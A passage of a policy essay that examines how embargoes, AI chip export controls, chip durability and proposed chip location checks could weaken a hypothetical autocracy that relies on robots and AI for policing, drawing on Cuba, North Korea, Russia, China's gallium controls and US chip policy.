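| Food | Most countries could grow enough for a small group of essential people | Yes, grain keeps for years |
| Fuel | Only with oil, gas or coal of its own | Crude oil keeps for decades, diesel for about a year without treatment |
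| Electricity | Yes, though often with imported turbines or solar panels | Batteries cover hours or days |
| Gallium, rare earths and similar minerals | Few countries refine them, and China dominates | Yes, the quantities are small |
| Batteries, motors, bearings, sensors | Only a few industrial states make the whole range | For some years, though batteries age on the shelf |
| Machine tools | Even fewer states make the most precise ones | They last for decades but need parts |

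Stockpiles can weaken a mineral embargo, even when few countries produce the mineral, because minerals are cheap to store. Schnebele (2026) estimates in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary, that the United States used about 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025 and paid an average of $580 a kilogram for imported metal. At that price, ten years' supply would have cost roughly $110 million, but American users held only about nine weeks' worth at the end of the year. Governments tend to consider stockpiling after a shortage has started. Hart and Funaiole (2026) point out in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that large purchases at that stage raise the price and worsen the shortage. A ruler who expected an embargo could buy early, but he would still need factories to turn the metal into components.

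Fuel is much harder to store in the quantities a country burns, and Cuba ran short in 2026 when deliveries nearly stopped. In January President Trump threatened tariffs on any country that shipped fuel to the island. Mexico and Venezuela, once its main suppliers, sent none after that. By mid-May the country had no diesel, fuel oil or reserves, the energy minister said, and many parts of Havana were without power for 20 to 22 hours a day, according to Business Standard's *Havana faces up to 22-hour blackouts as Cuba runs out of diesel* (2026). Only one large tanker, a Russian one, had delivered crude oil since December. In July the national grid collapsed, leaving 9.6 million people without electricity, according to South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026). The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026) counted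 eight national collapses in the year by mid-October.

The United States did this mostly by threatening other countries. Mexico has far more to lose in its trade with the United States than in its sales to Cuba, so a threat was enough. But in July, after six months of the blockade, Cuba's president was still in office and denouncing Washington's "strangulation" of the island. The UN called the blockade unlawful and said it undermined Cubans' rights to food, education, health and water.

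Such blackouts might not much affect a state that powered its own machines first. If it had 100,000 patrol robots, each drawing 500 watts on average, they would need 50 megawatts. Cuba installed 1,300 megawatts of solar panels in two years. If the panels deliver a fifth of their rated output, averaged over day and night, they would supply about 260 megawatts, five times what the robots need. In practice Cuba wastes much of its solar power because its grid is unstable, but a ruler could give the robots a small separate grid. The robot figures are guesses, but they suggest that a fuel embargo could ground an automated air force and stop factories long before it disabled the ruler's guard.

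Solar panels also give foreign suppliers less leverage than diesel does, because imported panels can run for decades with some replacement of batteries and electronics, while imported diesel has to be delivered every month. Foreign leverage over an automated autocracy's energy supply would therefore be greatest while it was still building its solar capacity, and a ruler who foresaw this would try to finish before giving anyone a reason to use that leverage.

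### Oil exporters and their customers

A government that lived off machines would most resemble today's oil-funded governments. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's *The Rentier State* (1987) describes rentier states, which get most of their income from abroad as payment for a natural resource, with only a small part of the population helping to produce it. Such a government can hand out money instead of collecting taxes, and citizens who pay little tax have a weaker claim to a say in how the country is run.

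Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) uses data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross found that states more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences such as income, and not only in the Middle East. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending relieved the pressure for democracy, that oil governments spent more on internal security, and that oil wealth failed to move people into the kinds of work and education that help them to organise. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in 2011. They followed countries over a much longer period and found that oil did not generally make a country more autocratic. If they are right, rulers who found oil were often autocrats already, and the money at most helped them to remain autocrats.

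An automated autocracy could use oil revenue to buy parts for its machines. That revenue would come from foreign customers, who could in principle refuse to buy until the ruler treated his people better. They have seldom tried this, and most oil sanctions have been about a government's foreign or military policy, such as Iran's nuclear programme or Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The World Bank made the most careful attempt to protect an oil exporter's citizens. When it helped finance a pipeline from Chad to the coast of Cameroon in 2000, it required Chad to pass a law reserving most of the oil revenue for purposes such as health and education and saving a tenth for future generations. Oil began to flow in 2003. Around the end of 2005, with rebels threatening the capital, Chad's parliament rewrote the law so that the money could also pay for security. The bank suspended its loans, and President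 Idriss Déby threatened to stop oil production. The two sides reached a compromise, but in 2008 Chad used its oil income to repay the bank early, and the bank withdrew. The bank had leverage only while Chad needed its money, and the oil companies kept pumping throughout.

In October 2023 the United States used its power as a buyer on behalf of Venezuela's citizens, suspending oil sanctions for six months in return for a promise of a competitive election. The government then kept the leading opposition candidate, María Corina Machado, off the ballot, and Washington reimposed the sanctions in April 2024. Nicolás Maduro claimed victory that July, although tallies collected by the opposition showed he had lost. An honest vote would have removed him from office, and no amount of oil revenue could make up for that. An automated autocrat would face the same choice but have less to fear from refusing,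 since he could manage on a smaller income.

### North Korea

North Korea's foreign trade has collapsed twice in the past 35 years without bringing down the regime. The first collapse came after 1990, when the Soviet Union stopped subsidising its ally. Fuel and fertiliser ran short, harvests failed, floods worsened the food shortage, and a famine followed in the mid-1990s. *Famine in North Korea* (2007), by Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, estimates that it killed between 600,000 and one million people, or 3 to 5 per cent of the population. Kim Jong Il, who took over from his father in 1994 as the famine was beginning, ruled until he died in 2011.

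North Korea's government caused the second collapse in trade itself by closing the border in early 2020 to keep out the pandemic. KOTRA, South Korea's trade agency, estimates that recorded trade fell from $3.2 billion in 2019 to $0.7 billion in 2021. The regime kept testing missiles. Few governments have cut themselves off so thoroughly, and the regime's survival suggests that a dictatorship can last at least a couple of years on very few imports.

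Haggard and Noland found that as foreign food aid arrived, the North Korean government bought less food abroad. The aid saved lives but also freed money for other uses. Foreign governments cared more about feeding North Koreans than their ruler did, which gave him leverage over the donors. A ruler with no use for his population would be in an even stronger position, because withholding food would hurt only people he did not need.

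China has great potential leverage over North Korea because it has accounted for more than nine tenths of the country's recorded trade for about a decade and supplies most of its oil. In 2016 and 2017 it voted for UN sanctions that banned North Korea's exports of coal and textiles and capped its oil imports. But it has never cut off the oil entirely, probably because it fears a collapse on its border more than it dislikes the regime's weapons. Unlike the neighbour in the pipeline example, China can't close the valve without much harm to itself, and Pyongyang knows it. Since 2023 Russia has also been buying North Korean shells and paying partly in fuel and food, so North Korea no longer has to rely on China alone. The trade figures make it hard to accept the claim in a Deccan Herald opinion piece that North Korea has no willing partners.

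North Korea's survival shows how much hardship a ruler can pass on to people he doesn't need. But the country isn't automated, and it has to feed at least the soldiers and officials the regime depends on, including many in its very large army. Its survival is weaker evidence about whether a regime could maintain an automated army on so little trade, because soldiers can eat local rice, but robots need supplies that North Korea doesn't make in quantity.

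### Russia since 2022

Russia exports far more than North Korea and imports the kinds of parts that an automated army would need. The European Union was its largest oil customer before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that December the EU banned most imports of seaborne Russian crude. India bought about 2 per cent of its crude from Russia before the war and more than a third in 2023. China also bought more, and both countries got a discount, so sanctions reduced Russia's income without stopping the trade.

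Russia also kept importing electronics despite the sanctions. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, calculated that Russia's imports of goods important for making weapons were only about 10 per cent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Moscow, writes that too many components still reached Russian weapons makers, mostly from China but also from democracies. Chips are small and cheap, and an intermediary in a third country can buy them on behalf of a fictitious washing machine factory.

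In 2025, while Russia's oil and gas revenue was falling, the pressure on its finances was more serious than the pressure on its supply of parts. In 2026 the war with Iran made oil scarce. By September Brent, the international benchmark, was above $105 a barrel, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S.-Iran Escalation to Delay Oil Flow Recovery Into Next Year, IEA Says* (2026). The New Arab reported that Washington proposed lifting some of the sanctions on Russia to bring prices down, and that the Group of Seven rejected the idea. High prices presumably help Russia, though it has also had problems with its own supplies. A government that sanctions an oil exporter needs some spare supply in the oil market, which an unrelated war can remove.

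McFaul concludes that if the United States and its allies could not isolate Russia's much smaller economy, they should not expect to isolate China's. He adds that China imports vast amounts of fossil fuel, much of it in ships that an enemy could stop in wartime. Exploiting that vulnerability would take a navy and carry the risks of a war between nuclear powers.

### When the autocracy is the supplier

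An automated autocracy might also sell goods that other states cannot do without. China is not an automated autocracy, but it has shown how a government can use such a position. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radar, lasers and power electronics. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States in retaliation for American restrictions on chips. It suspended the ban for a year after a summit in October 2025. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, while keeping the licences and a ban on sales to American military users.

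Analysts disagree about how well this worked. The Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, an Indian study, concludes that it mostly failed. Prices for high-purity gallium rose by more than 200 per cent, but American consumption did not fall, and buyers turned to Japan, Germany and Canada. Schnebele's figures give this conclusion limited support, as consumption rose slightly from 18,700 kilograms in 2024 to 19,000 in 2025.

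Hart and Funaiole write that countries such as Germany and Japan produce little or no new gallium. They recover it from the waste of semiconductor factories, which originally came from Chinese metal. China's exports of raw gallium fell by 94 per cent in 2025 and had not recovered by the spring of 2026, when the price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram. New producers elsewhere will not reach full capacity until mid-2027 at the earliest, four years after the first controls. Traders have also smuggled gallium out under false labels, much as others have smuggled chips into Russia.

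Both accounts can be right. The United States got through 2025 with recycling, rerouted supplies and higher prices, a good result for a country with no production of its own. But these may not be enough if demand rises quickly. A battery of THAAD, an American missile defence system, needs about 77 kilograms of gallium, and Iranian strikes reportedly damaged or destroyed several batteries in 2026. Schnebele notes that gallium has no effective substitute in many defence uses.

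The results for other minerals were just as uneven. Exports of rare-earth magnets fell after China imposed controls in April 2025 but soon rebounded, and then passed their earlier level, according to *China's export controls* by the consultancy Sinolytics. Exports of the rare earths dysprosium and terbium recovered only partly, and antimony exports did not recover. The Swedish National China Centre (2025) found that some countries, notably the United States and the Netherlands, had in effect lost access to some minerals before China announced any ban. Rhodium Group reports that in February 2026 China barred sales of goods with military uses to 20 Japanese firms and tried to stop foreign companies from selling to them, but lacked the trained staff abroad to check whether they complied.

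China used its trade controls to secure a truce with the United States, but the truce has been fragile. Just before the two countries' presidents met in November 2026, Washington tightened its rules on advanced chips again, and Beijing warned of countermeasures.

In a contest between a democracy and an automated autocracy, only the democracy would have Hirschman's domestic lobby. American firms that run short of gallium can press their government to settle. If the United States cut off an automated autocracy, the firms and workers harmed there would have no government they could press to do the same. Shortages would affect the autocrat only if they reached his own machines or income.

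Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, which it began after American and Israeli strikes in February 2026, shows how much damage a far weaker state can do. About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait before the war, compared with 7.6 million in August. Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026) reports that the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels by November, according to the International Energy Agency. More than four billion people live in countries that get over 30 per cent of their oil through the strait. Most of these countries had no part in the war, and the poorest have suffered most. Iran had already been under heavy sanctions for years, so other states could not punish it much further through trade, and force did not quickly reopen the strait.

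But importers and other exporters adapted. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates increased the oil they sent through ports outside the strait from 4.1 million barrels a day in February to 7.8 million in June, until attacks in the Red Sea cut this to 5.5 million in August. The agency's members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves. By October, Gulf crude exports were back to 82 per cent of their pre-war volume, according to Asianet Newsable's *Iran Attacks* (2026). The agency estimates that if the strait stays dangerous for years, new pipelines, other suppliers and lower demand could cut the oil that needs to pass through it to 8.5 million barrels a day by 2030 and below 2 million by 2035, as Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026) reports.

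On those estimates, Iran would lose most of its hold over the world's oil supply within a decade. An embargo on an automated autocracy would probably weaken in a similar way if the regime had the money and engineering capacity to replace what it lost. A rich industrial regime might do this in only a few years. A regime as poor as North Korea's might never manage it, but it would also have had trouble building a robot army.

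## What a cut-off from foreign AI chips would do, and how fast

AI chips, the specialised processors used in large numbers to train and run AI systems, may be the hardest things for an automated state to make for itself. An automated police force would need them to interpret camera footage, read messages and direct robots. Only a few companies in a few countries can make good ones. But chips, unlike diesel, are not consumed by use, so a regime with a stockpile could keep operating after sales stopped. The effect of a cut-off therefore depends on how fast chips wear out and how much computing power other states add in the meantime.

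### Who can block the supply

The American company Nvidia designs the AI chips that dominate the market, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced of these machines, and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply other tools. A finished AI chip also contains high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Most of it comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

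The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan can each block a step in making AI chips that most regimes would struggle to replace. The United States can also restrict exports from the other four, because its foreign direct product rule applies American law to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Since late 2023, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), anyone in the world has needed an American licence to send controlled chips to a company headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo, or to that company's foreign subsidiaries. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

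A regime with its own chip factories would still need foreign help, because engineers from foreign toolmakers service the machines. The original version of the Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have barred firms such as ASML from servicing some of their machines in China. Lawmakers have softened it so that the firms would need American permission, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, which gives the Dutch government a reason to resist further restrictions.

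An autocracy in the United States would also depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory, but it would be much harder to deprive of computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China.

### How long a stock of chips lasts

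Suppose that sales stop when a regime owns a stock of computing power K0, and that a constant share of its chips, δ (delta), fails for good every year. After t years the regime has

K(t) = K0 × e^(−δt)

left, and the stock falls to some lower level k after

t = ln(K0/k) / δ

years. If policing needs only a tenth of the stock, because the other chips were doing research or running factories, then K0/k is 10 and its logarithm is 2.3. At δ = 0.1, a loss of roughly 10 per cent a year, the police machines have enough computing power for 23 years. At δ = 0.3 they run short in just under 8.

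Published data on chips in data centres mostly point to losses below 30 per cent a year. Meta trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, and over 54 days faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times and faulty memory 72 times, according to Data Center Dynamics. If each of these interruptions meant a dead chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail in a year, TrendForce reports. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a higher rate of one failure per chip every 50,000 hours, or about 18 per cent a year.

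Most interruptions don't destroy a chip, however. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois computer with 1,168 Nvidia chips. Technicians could clear many faults by resetting the chip or restarting the machine, and the machines were available 99.5 per cent of the time on average. An unsigned note, *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, estimates permanent chip losses at about 4 per cent a year, using data from Delta and elsewhere.

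The longest record of chip failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) covers almost seven years of them. Technicians often had to replace the chip after the two main types of failure, so these failures are closer to real losses. Cooling made a large difference. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of over 30,000 of Titan's chips, confirms that those at the top were less likely to survive. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the survival curves as showing that over 95 per cent of chips in the bottom section lasted three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent of the best-placed chips and more than 60 per cent of the worst-placed were still working.

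Another estimate puts the lifespan much lower, at one to three years. Tom's Hardware attributed it to an unnamed architect at Google's parent company, whose identity it said it could not verify. Goedecke traced the claim to an anonymous investor's post that seems to quote a paid interview. As counterevidence, he cites Google's statement that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

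| Basis for the loss rate | Yearly loss | Years until a tenth of the stock is left |
|---|---|---|
| Best-placed chips in Titan's bottom section, from Goedecke | under 2% | over 100, on paper |
| Permanent failures only, from *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* | 4% | 58 |
| Worst-placed chips in Titan's bottom section, from Goedecke | under 9% | over 27 |
| Meta's interruptions, each counted as a dead chip, from TrendForce | 9% | 26 |
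| Failures every 50,000 hours, each counted as a dead chip, from Epoch AI | 18% | 13 |
| The unnamed architect's claim, with an average life of two years | 50% | 5 |

The longest times in the table go far beyond the evidence. The formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, but nobody has run a data centre for 50 years to test this. Power supplies, fans and network switches also break, though more countries can make those. Still, a regime could probably use its chips for policing for well over a decade if it kept them cool and took spare parts from dead machines.

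Companies usually replace AI chips before they wear out. Each new generation does more work per watt, so a data centre with limited electricity earns more by upgrading, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). A regime that couldn't buy the new generation would keep its old chips running.

Everything so far assumes that policing needs a tenth of the stock, which is a guess. If machines also ran the army, the offices and the factories, the regime might need half the stock, and at a loss of 9 per cent a year it would have too few chips in under eight years. If it needed every chip it had, it would be short within months. The more of the state a ruler had automated, the sooner a cut-off would affect control at home. Better software would delay the shortage by letting the same chips do more. If the computing power needed for policing fell by more than 9 per cent a year, the police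 machines would never run short of chips.

A regime can also replace some of its losses by making or smuggling chips. If it adds p units of computing power a year, the stock stops shrinking at p/δ, where additions equal losses. At a 9 per cent annual loss, the regime can hold a tenth of its original stock by adding only 0.9 per cent of the original stock each year. A cut-off that stopped 95 per cent of imports might therefore still leave enough computing power for the police.

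The calculation covers only data centres. Robots, drones and cameras carry their own smaller processors, the kind of commodity chip still found in Russian cruise missiles (Fortune, 2026).

### Falling behind other states

While the regime's stock shrinks, its rivals keep buying. If their computing power grows at a rate g, the regime's stock relative to theirs, R, changes as

R(t) = R0 × e^(−(δ+g)t)

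According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, the same pace. This makes g in the formula about 0.92. With a 9 per cent loss rate, the regime would keep just over a third of its relative position after one year and a tenth after 2.3 years. Its domestic stock would take 26 years to fall to a tenth of its original size.

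Chip failures, which matter so much for control at home, account for hardly any of this relative decline. If no chip ever failed, the regime would still fall to a tenth of its starting position in 2.5 years. If half its chips failed each year, that fall would still take more than a year and a half.

Growth of 2.5 times a year can't continue indefinitely, because someone has to pay for the chips and power them. It has already slowed from roughly six times a year in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. If it slowed to 30 per cent a year, the regime's position relative to its rivals would take 6.5 years to fall to a tenth of its starting level, a quarter of the 26 years the same decline would take at home. For any given threshold, the decline at home takes 1 + g/δ times as long as the decline relative to rivals, so the two would take equally long only if rivals stopped adding chips.

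So a cut-off would very probably reduce a regime's computing power relative to its rivals' long before it weakened the regime's control at home. The loss of computing power is less certain to make the regime much weaker. If AI systems end up designing the best weapons, a state with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could be in serious trouble. But a ruler who only wants to repel an invasion may need just enough computing power to fly the drones he has, and a nuclear warhead needs hardly any.

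Denial could also be much more effective if it came early. If sales stopped when a regime had automated only a small part of its police, the ruler would still depend on policemen and would have trouble replacing the rest of them, so the cut-off would preserve the domestic check on his power. The same cut-off ten years later, after he had bought the machines and the chips to run them, would leave him in control for a long time.

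### American controls on China since 2022

The United States has imposed a partial cut-off since 7 October 2022, restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The official aim was to slow China's military modernisation. But according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), such chips also power surveillance of religious and ethnic minorities and political dissidents in China.

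The 2022 rules included a limit on how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia designed versions for China that stayed under it. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped that limit and began to restrict chips by performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not get around the rules by using many smaller chips. The 2023 rules also extended licence requirements to more countries and brought American limits on chipmaking tools closer to Dutch and Japanese ones, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes.

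Washington has been less consistent since. In 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a weak chip Nvidia had made to comply with the rules, and then allowed them again. That December it approved licences for the far more powerful H200, and Chinese companies began to place orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped those sales. A new rule that month required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule also restricted foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

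Officials disagreed openly about how strict to be. The Treasury secretary said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips to China, but that the Commerce Department had not. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that President Trump called both views acceptable. Congress has tried to make reversals in export policy harder. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, though neither chamber had yet passed the final version. The act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

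Smugglers have supplied a large part of the computing power that export rules are meant to keep from China. A front company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all AI computing power in China.

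Trade statistics are consistent with this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* cites a Financial Times investigation that found a network of middlemen selling Nvidia's best chips, some already installed in server racks.

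Chinese-made chips are much further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's total is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

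Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign components. The 910C, its best chip in 2025, contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. China's largest memory maker is only beginning to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. American controls also keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Epoch does not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030.

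A police state could still do a good deal with computing power equal to 1 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 230,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's smuggling figures imply that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a tenth of those were enough for policing, and 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, China would have to replace about 18,000 H100-equivalents annually, less than a twelfth of that 1 per cent. Nobody outside the Chinese security services knows how much they use, and the margin would shrink if they used much more. But Huawei's chips would probably be good enough for policing, since a camera network does not need the newest processor.

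The gap between the United States and China is much narrower in AI models than in chips. *US vs China*, a website that collects statistics on the rivalry, cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which puts the best American models only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese ones, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. A small lead on a test may understate the lead in practice. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Chinese firms have also been able to rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Still, the figures suggest that a state with much less computing power can follow closely behind the leader, at least while the leader's methods and models are easy to learn from. An automated autocracy with a tenth of its rivals' chips might fall behind in ability by much less than a factor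 of ten.

### Did the controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency?

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the controls work and should stay. It calculates that even if Huawei multiplied its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. It also warns that if Washington had allowed the sale of three million H200s in 2026, China would have gained more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. If China's stock is two million H100-equivalents, as estimated, that sale would have made it about two and a half times as large. If the stock shrinks by 9 per cent a year, the sale would have added ten years to the time it could support any given level of policing.

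Export controls create a shorter delay than one might expect from the gap in output. Nvidia produces about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei. But if Huawei's output grows 2.5 times a year, as Nvidia's has, it will reach Nvidia's present level in about three and a half years. Epoch expects Huawei to grow more slowly because of the shortage of memory. If growth everywhere slowed to 30 per cent a year, Huawei would need about twelve years to reach that level.

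Critics reply that the controls gave China a reason to build what it used to buy. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that they were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Geopolitechs describes how the shift could become permanent as Chinese customers get used to local suppliers and programmers learn Huawei's software. If Washington later relaxes its rules, few customers may want to return to Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

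Many of the people making these arguments have a stake in the outcome, since the controls reduce Nvidia's sales and give Huawei protected customers. The timing also weakens their case. China was building up its own chip industry years before 2022, so it is hard to say how much of Huawei's progress came from the controls. The foreign processors and memory in the 910C suggest that China was less self-sufficient in 2025 than the production figures implied.

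I think both readings are partly right, and for an automated autocracy they concern different dangers. Controls can keep a regime years behind its rivals in total computing power. They can also push it to build its own small, inferior chip industry, which would be enough to keep its police machines running whatever other states did later.

A government that has already stopped selling chips to an autocracy has little left to threaten it with. If the United States kept selling, it could demand better treatment of prisoners in return for the next shipment, but every shipment would add to a stock that lasts for years. A threatened cut-off would take a decade or more to hamper the police, so this bargaining power is probably worth less than limiting the stock, unless the ruler cares a great deal about keeping up with other states.

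### Chips that report their location or stop working

Smuggling succeeds partly because nobody knows where a chip goes after its first sale. Under the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, companies could export advanced chips only if the chips had a mechanism for checking their location. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

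The method Transformer describes relies on a secret identity built into each modern chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer within five milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, could not answer in less than 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip appear farther away, but can't make it appear closer.

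He can, however, disconnect it. A chip in a closed government data centre would never respond, but it would go on working. The seller would learn that the chip was missing and could refuse to supply the same customer again, which would make large-scale smuggling harder.

A mechanism for disabling chips remotely would change that. In one design, a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence, which its maker renews every few months. If renewals stopped, chips on six-month licences would all stop working within six months, whatever their natural failure rate. This is the only chip measure that could quickly disable a machine police force. But it would not affect chips the regime had already bought without the mechanism, and a ruler who knew about it would run his police on inferior chips from a supplier who couldn't switch them off. The Chip Security Act requires location checks but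 not a way to disable chips remotely.

Chipmakers have objected even to the checks. An industry group that includes Nvidia said tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the feature would create new vulnerabilities in the chips, including those that allied countries buy. An intruder might learn where a government keeps its computers, and might be able to shut them down if the chips also had an off switch.

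Buyers also worry that a foreign government might order the maker to use the feature against them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and the company denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. Allied governments could reasonably share the concern, because an American president who could disable data centres in Germany or South Korea would have a good deal of influence there.

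The bill's supporters think checks would make wider sales possible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that without checks the Commerce Department must choose between broad bans, which drive customers to Chinese suppliers, and easy approvals, which let chips leak. A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, and the leaders who agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the defence bill agreed to attach this one too. An earlier version of the bill, in the House Rules Committee (2025) papers, gave the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

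On 30 November 2026, days before senators questioned Huang about diverted chips, Nvidia said that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software. A dishonest customer can remove software more easily than a function built into the chip, but the announcement makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking can't work.

### Amodei's case for refusing chips to autocracies

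In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made one of the most prominent arguments for denying China AI chips. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* names four uses of AI that autocracies could turn against their own citizens, which The Decoder summarises as swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI systems that advise on strategy. He wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Quartz). At the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month, he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to TBPN Digest (2026), he also said that leaders of Chinese AI companies say the embargo is holding them back.

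On the figures above, a chip cut-off would reduce some of these four dangers more than others. A strategic adviser is useful mainly if it is better than the rival's, so a regime short of chips would soon lose much of the benefit of having one. But surveillance needs only enough computing power to process one country's cameras and messages, and China already has that. Amodei's case better supports stopping a regime from building the system than weakening one that already has it.

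His company also gains from the policy. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Amodei said at Davos that it had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model. Fewer chips for China would presumably help keep it that way, and would leave more for American buyers, including large ones like Anthropic. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration service track migrants. The contract does not make the argument about China wrong, but it raises the question of whether a company that sells to one government's security services is the right judge of which governments are safe.

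Nvidia has a financial reason to oppose a cut-off. In the three months to October 2026 it earned $2.4 billion in the region that includes China, even though it was selling only less advanced chips there. Senator Jim Banks says the company spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill to give American customers priority. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Banks in December 2026 that American companies should get the best chips, and said he didn't recall calling the bill detrimental to the United States.

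Another objection is that a cut-off would also hurt the people who live under these governments. If AI brings the medical and economic gains that Amodei expects, withholding chips from China also withholds some of those gains from 1.4 billion people, most of whom have no say in how the state uses its cameras. ChinaTalk raised this tension with him in an interview after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The problem would be worse in an automated autocracy, because the police would get chips first and hospitals would get what was left.

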